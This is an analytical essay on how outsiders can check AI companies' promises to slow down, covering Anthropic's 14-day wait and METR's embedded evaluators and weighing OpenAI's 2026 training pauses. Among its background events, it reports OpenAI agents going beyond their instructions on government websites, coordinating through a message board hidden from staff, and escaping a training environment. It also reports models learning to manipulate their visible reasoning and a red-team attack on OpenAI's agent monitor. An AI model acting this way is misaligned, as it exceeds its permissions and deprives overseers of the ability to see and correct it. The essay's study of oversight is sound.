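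When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, an outsider who applied the industry's figure to Anthropic would have got a very different answer.

METR's team finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, so the estimate cannot show whether the company slowed down in November. It can serve as a rough baseline for a later assessment. If the next figure were 1.7, for example, it would be well within the margin of error.

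### The gap between internal and public models

The signs in the table are weakest for models that a company uses but does not sell. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

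OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The article drew on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, although worried employees are more likely to talk. It is no surprise that companies have stronger models internally, since every model is internal before its release, but outsiders don't know how far ahead these models are. If a company's internal models were six months ahead of its public ones and followed METR's trend, they could handle tasks about three times as long as the public models can.

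Amodei announced Anthropic's release pause six days after the Axios article. The pause does not restrict internal use, so the longer it lasts, the less anyone can infer about the company's research from the products it sells.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things companies could report: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

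That is a steep rise in six months, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings it is based on. Leading a piece of work under supervision is also far less than replacing researchers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

The 26 per cent figure measures how much Anthropic relies on AI, so it cannot show whether the company is keeping its 14-day wait. The previous model would go on leading research during a wait, so the share might not fall. A strict limit on recursive self-improvement, however, should make the share level off. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing. Outsiders could test this if Anthropic keeps publishing the numbers and does not change the method.

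California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the public does not receive them.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's main answer to this blind spot is to let outside assessors into the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture.

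METR staff began working at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei announced the commitment. Part of what he promised was therefore already happening, which makes the promise more credible but means it changed less than it seemed to.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. The two arrangements differ in almost every respect.

| | METR at Anthropic | US bank supervisors |
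|---|---|---|
| Who are they? | Employees of a non-profit | Government examiners, with permanent teams at the largest banks |
| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, by invitation | Any of the bank's records, by law |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free use of its models | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees |
| What may they publish? | Their findings, minus what Anthropic redacts as confidential | Formal enforcement orders, but almost nothing else about a particular bank |
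| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic can withdraw access | The legislature, by changing the law |
| What can they order? | Nothing | Changes in practice, fines and the removal of managers |

#### How independent they are

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting these criteria. Donations fund it, and its *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It took no payment for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Claude, mostly to analyse data. Accenture's case is more doubtful because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies, and outsiders have reason to ask how it meets the criteria.

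*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to the people it assesses, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

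The complaint that METR lacks authority is correct, because nothing it finds can oblige Anthropic to stop a training run. The complaint about staffing is also reasonable. The autumn assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work.

METR's record is some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but wrote that the evidence was "inadequate to establish this". Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would have left out this criticism. METR also disclosed that one member of its autumn team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague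 without that conflict had checked that member's work.

Bank supervision shows that legal authority is not enough either. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The warnings were confidential, so depositors could not act on them. METR cannot give orders, so its value as a check depends mostly on how freely it can warn the public.

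#### What they may publish

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic used neither power, but the review rested only on the company's internal report. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic has no veto under the October arrangement. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

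These terms soon faced a hard test in the November assessment, where METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but the redactions removed much of the evidence that outsiders would need to check METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

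In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company could choose the friendliest evaluator. By that standard, the November assessment was only a partial success.

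#### What they have found so far

Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain estimate in the unpublished version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it considered it plausible that the total exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

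METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The most important gap concerns computing power. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its chips between capability and safety research, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the dropped check is not evidence that Anthropic's own figures are wrong. But moving chips away from capability research would be one of the clearest signs of a slowdown, and Anthropic itself proposed the measure in September. Whether it allows the check next time will be a good test of its commitment to embedded evaluators.

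#### What other companies have done

Other companies have given METR temporary access. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a one-month pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Later in the year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use. A METR employee had also found several new weaknesses at Anthropic in March.

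These exercises had end dates and narrow subjects, so none could verify a promise to slow down. METR does not list xAI among its past partners, although xAI and the other signatories of the White House Accord have each promised to let an outside auditor test their controls.

### A dated checklist

Most people who want to check a promise will never have inside access to the company. They can still prepare, and they have to do most of the work before there is anything to check. For Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, the preparation might look like this.

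1. Record the promise on the day it appears, which for the 14-day wait was 30 November 2026. Copy the exact words, including the limit to models that advance the frontier and Amodei's description of the voluntary steps as experiments.
2. Save the page on the same day. Send it to a public archive, which adds an independent date, and keep your own copy. Do the same for the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic might later add the wait to it.
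3. Write down what would count as a breach before any evidence arrives. Using a covered model for capability research on day 10 is a breach. Using it for security work is not. If Anthropic announces that the experiment is over, it has withdrawn the promise without breaking it. If it uses an improved model at once and explains that the model did not advance the frontier, the case is disputed, and you need to know who decided and on what grounds.
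4. List the evidence that would settle the question and who has it. You would need the date on which training ended and records of which model did which research. Anthropic has both, and its evaluators could ask to see them. Write to Anthropic and METR by mid-December to ask whether either will report on compliance.
5. Set the review dates. On 31 January 2027, check whether Anthropic has resumed pretraining and whether the policy now mentions the wait. On 31 May, six months after the essay, look for a report from the evaluators. On 30 November, decide whether the experiment has lasted a year.
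6. At each review, choose one verdict: not yet tested, kept, broken, withdrawn, disputed or impossible to tell. Do not count silence as "kept".

The commitment may well still be untested in January, because Anthropic will not start pretraining its next generation before then and the wait begins only when training ends. The wait could apply sooner if the company improves an existing model enough to advance the frontier.

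Suppose Anthropic releases a new model on 1 June 2027 and states that its training ended on 20 March. The 14-day waiting period would have run until 3 April. The release date doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its promise, because it falls two months after the wait ended. If METR reports that it examined the research records for those 14 days and found no capability work by the new model, the verdict is "kept". If Anthropic only states that it complied, the verdict is "impossible to tell", because the only evidence is the company's own statement.

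In that case, the outsider should make a narrower request. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to publish its research records because they would reveal its methods. It would have a much weaker reason to stop METR from confirming, in one sentence, that METR had checked those records.

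## A full assessment worked through: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI is harder to assess than Anthropic because it has published neither an S-1 nor a fixed waiting period for its new models. But it stopped some of its training twice in 2026, so outsiders can judge it by its conduct as well as its statements.

### The record from June to November

In June OpenAI mostly addressed governments. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on the 3rd, proposed federal rules that would build on existing state laws. It said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The same month OpenAI published a plan by Altman and Pachocki that called for an international body able to coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The plan also made an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals.

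On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said that the incident had forced it to pause training. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, and Pachocki signed it. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which ties the company more closely to the statement than its employees' signatures do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is the fullest account of the pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" tier of cybersecurity risk. Smaller training runs, other research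 and product work continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Six days after OpenAI published its account, news broke that it had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after finding that Astra might be critical. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". On 12 September, Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and two days later he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases", which are documented arguments that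 a system is safe enough, before training runs it expects to make its models much more capable.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Within hours it paused again. It stopped training its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

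OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. On November 22 it published its record of pretraining loss, and on November 24 it responded to a report of its employees' fears by saying new safety requirements could slow its releases. On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

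### The strongest promise

In the November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is a preference, and they named no action that anyone could use to test it. Pachocki made a firmer statement in his September essay, promising that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

| Field | What the promise contains |
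|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | OpenAI, though only its chief scientist signed the essay |
| To what act? | Withholding "further scaling", with no list of the kinds of training that count |
| From when? | At once |
| Under what condition? | None concerning rivals, but only "as needed" |
| Until when? | Open |
| On what evidence? | None promised |
| With what way out? | OpenAI can decide that restraint is not needed |

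The promise does not depend on what competitors do, which is unusual, but the words "as needed" leave everything else for OpenAI to decide. The safety cases that Altman described could make the promise much firmer. If OpenAI promised not to start a large training run until an outside evaluator had accepted its safety case, the promise would have the condition, end point and evidence it now lacks.

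On paper, OpenAI had already made a more specific promise, to pause development at the "critical" tier of its Preparedness Framework. August was the first real test of that promise, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. It could defend this by saying it had found only that Astra *might* be critical. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. A revision may well be sensible after three years, but until OpenAI finishes it, outsiders cannot know whether the promise to pause will survive. Pachocki's vaguer promise is therefore the better guide to what the company now says it will do.

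### What the promise would slow, and what it has cost

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long "as needed" would be, but the two-week pause gives a rough idea of how much using the promise once would slow OpenAI down. Suppose OpenAI would have needed 4 of the 14 days to repair its systems anyway, half its progress depended on the paused training, and other research made up for half of the lost progress. By the formula used earlier, the delay is (14 − 4) × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5 days. The hold on the largest run would add to that, depending on how long it lasted.

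The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that the automated monitors it runs alongside its models add roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work they cover. If that work accounts for half of the company's research computing, the same chips now do about 9 per cent less research. Over six months, OpenAI would lose a little over two weeks of progress if progress fell in proportion, and less if it bought more chips.

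OpenAI wrote in August that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It gave no dollar figure for either. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That is a small sum for OpenAI, and the expense resulted from an accident rather than restraint. Losing ground to rivals would matter far more, but OpenAI still released two major models within three months of its August statement.

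Several people and institutions could press OpenAI to keep its word, but none has a clear power to enforce this promise:

- **The OpenAI Foundation** could replace the directors, and its safety committee could halt a release but not a training run.
- **California's attorney general** could act if OpenAI wrote the promise into its safety framework and then ignored it.
- **The federal government** has influence over releases. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 and planned to approve customers one by one, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. But President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".
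- **Employees** could resign or speak out, as many did when they signed "Pacing the Frontier".

### The case that OpenAI means to slow down

One possibility, the restraint account, is that OpenAI would hold back training whenever its safety evidence fell short, even if rivals carried on. Pachocki's essay makes the best case for this account and also explains why such a company would keep building.

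Much of what researchers know about controlling AI came from work on stronger models. For instance, chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, became possible only when companies built models that reason this way. Defenders also need powerful models to find and repair security flaws before attackers use similar models to exploit them. A company that stopped developing stronger models altogether would give up this research and its ability to help defenders, along with its influence over what others do.

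Pachocki does not think any of this justifies racing. He admits that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and he expects progress to be limited more and more by how far monitoring can be trusted. So a sincere company would train, stop when it could no longer tell what its models were doing, and start again when it could. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, defended the August pause on similar grounds, arguing that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay.

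OpenAI has also built small pauses into its routine. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

### The case that it does not

The opposing view, the racing account, is that OpenAI stops only when continuing would hurt it more than stopping. Both of its pauses followed trouble with its own agents. According to Forlini, the agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face break-in by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described watching agents' logs closely as "101 of agent monitoring". A company that has lost track of its agents has to stop and repair its systems, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI.

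OpenAI also has to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, considered the August pause a legitimate effort but said even more researchers would have left without it. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people with safety backgrounds.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept moving towards what it had warned about. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company said it would eventually release Astra even as it paused parts of its work on the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day, up from modest amounts in January. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement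 because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

The statements also suited the company's interests. TechRadar pointed out that OpenAI published its June plan on the day it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Altman and Brockman called for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The education writer Stephen Downes read their two principles as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

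### Weighing the evidence

The table applies the updating rule described earlier. In each ratio, the first percentage applies if the restraint account is true, and the second if the racing account is true. All the percentages are rough guesses, and each is conditional on the rows above it.

| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for rules and a slowdown, and a postponed listing | 95 ÷ 95 = 1 | Both kinds of company could do this |
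| August pause, with the largest run on hold | 90 ÷ 70 = 1.3 | Any company would have had to repair its systems, though perhaps not hold back its largest run |
| Expensive monitoring | 90 ÷ 80 = 1.1 | A racing company also needs to control its agents |
| Asking California for a stronger law | 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 | The law would bind OpenAI, but also its rivals |
| September pause | 80 ÷ 40 = 2 | A racing company might have repaired the affected systems and kept training |
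| Research aimed at self-improvement | 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 | A sincere company might do this to stay influential, but a racing one almost certainly would |
| Two major releases about eleven weeks apart | 60 ÷ 75 = 0.8 | This fits racing better, but releases are a poor guide to training |
| Publishing pretraining loss | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 | This helps rivals, but also advertises OpenAI's progress |
| No limit of its own on 30 November | 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 | OpenAI had the data to propose one |

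The last two rows need some explanation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. But the figures are also flattering to OpenAI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Those numbers were already public when Altman and Brockman wrote eight days later, so they could have said that OpenAI would not go below 0.70 without an accepted safety case, but they proposed no number.

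Multiplying the unrounded ratios gives 2.34, so the evidence as a whole modestly favours the restraint account. The probability a reader should give that account also depends on their starting estimate. Someone who gives weight to OpenAI's apparent failure to supply its safety team with the computing power it had promised might start at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. The evidence raises those odds to 0.78 to 1, or 44 per cent. Someone who thinks that conduct in 2023 reveals little about 2026 might start at 50 per cent and would end at 70 per cent.

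| How the reader treats the evidence | Starting at 25% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 44% | 70% |
| Leaves out the September pause | 28% | 54% |
| Thinks the incidents forced both pauses, the monitoring and the request to California, and sets those four ratios to 1 | 18% | 40% |
| Thinks a sincere company would also aim at self-improvement, release quickly and name no limit, and sets those three ratios to 1 | 63% | 84% |

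The September pause affects the answer most, but it is also one of the items outsiders know least about. Condon linked it to the agents on government websites, which did little known harm. Constantin says that Altman and Brockman's November essay linked it to an agent that had escaped from a training environment, which would make the pause look more like an urgent repair. The pause's length matters even more than its cause. If it lasted six weeks and held back a run that was ready to start, a ratio of 4 would be reasonable, and the sceptical reader would end at 61 per cent. If it lasted three days, the ratio would be close to 1, and that reader would end near 28 per cent. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing when the pause ended and which runs it delayed.

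Readers who accept every fact in the record can therefore still reach estimates anywhere from 18 to 84 per cent. The calculation is useful mainly for showing where they disagree, and most of the gap comes from whether they judge OpenAI's pauses to be choices or repairs. The record supports much more confidence in a narrower conclusion. OpenAI will stop some of its training for a while after its models have done something alarming, but it has not yet shown that it will stop before that happens.

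### What would change the verdict by June 2027

The most informative thing OpenAI could do is hold back a large training run because its safety case was not good enough. There would have to be no incident beforehand, and an outside evaluator would have to confirm that the run was otherwise ready to start. Perhaps 40 per cent of companies that meant to slow down would do this within six months, compared with 8 per cent of those that didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Seeing it would raise the first reader's probability that OpenAI means to slow down from 44 to about 80 per cent, and the second reader's from 70 to about 92 per cent.

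The new Preparedness Framework could also change the answer before then. If it contains a limit on training, specifies who decides whether OpenAI has reached that limit, and keeps the promise to pause, California's attorney general could enforce those terms under SB 53. If it drops that promise, OpenAI will have withdrawn its most specific commitment soon after the first time it might have applied.

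Pachocki's measure could also provide evidence against OpenAI's sincerity. Suppose OpenAI reports by June that a model has reached a loss of 0.70, without having published a limit or a safety case for going that far. If 15 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of racing ones would do that, the likelihood ratio is one quarter, and the two readers' estimates that OpenAI is sincere would fall to 16 and 37 per cent.
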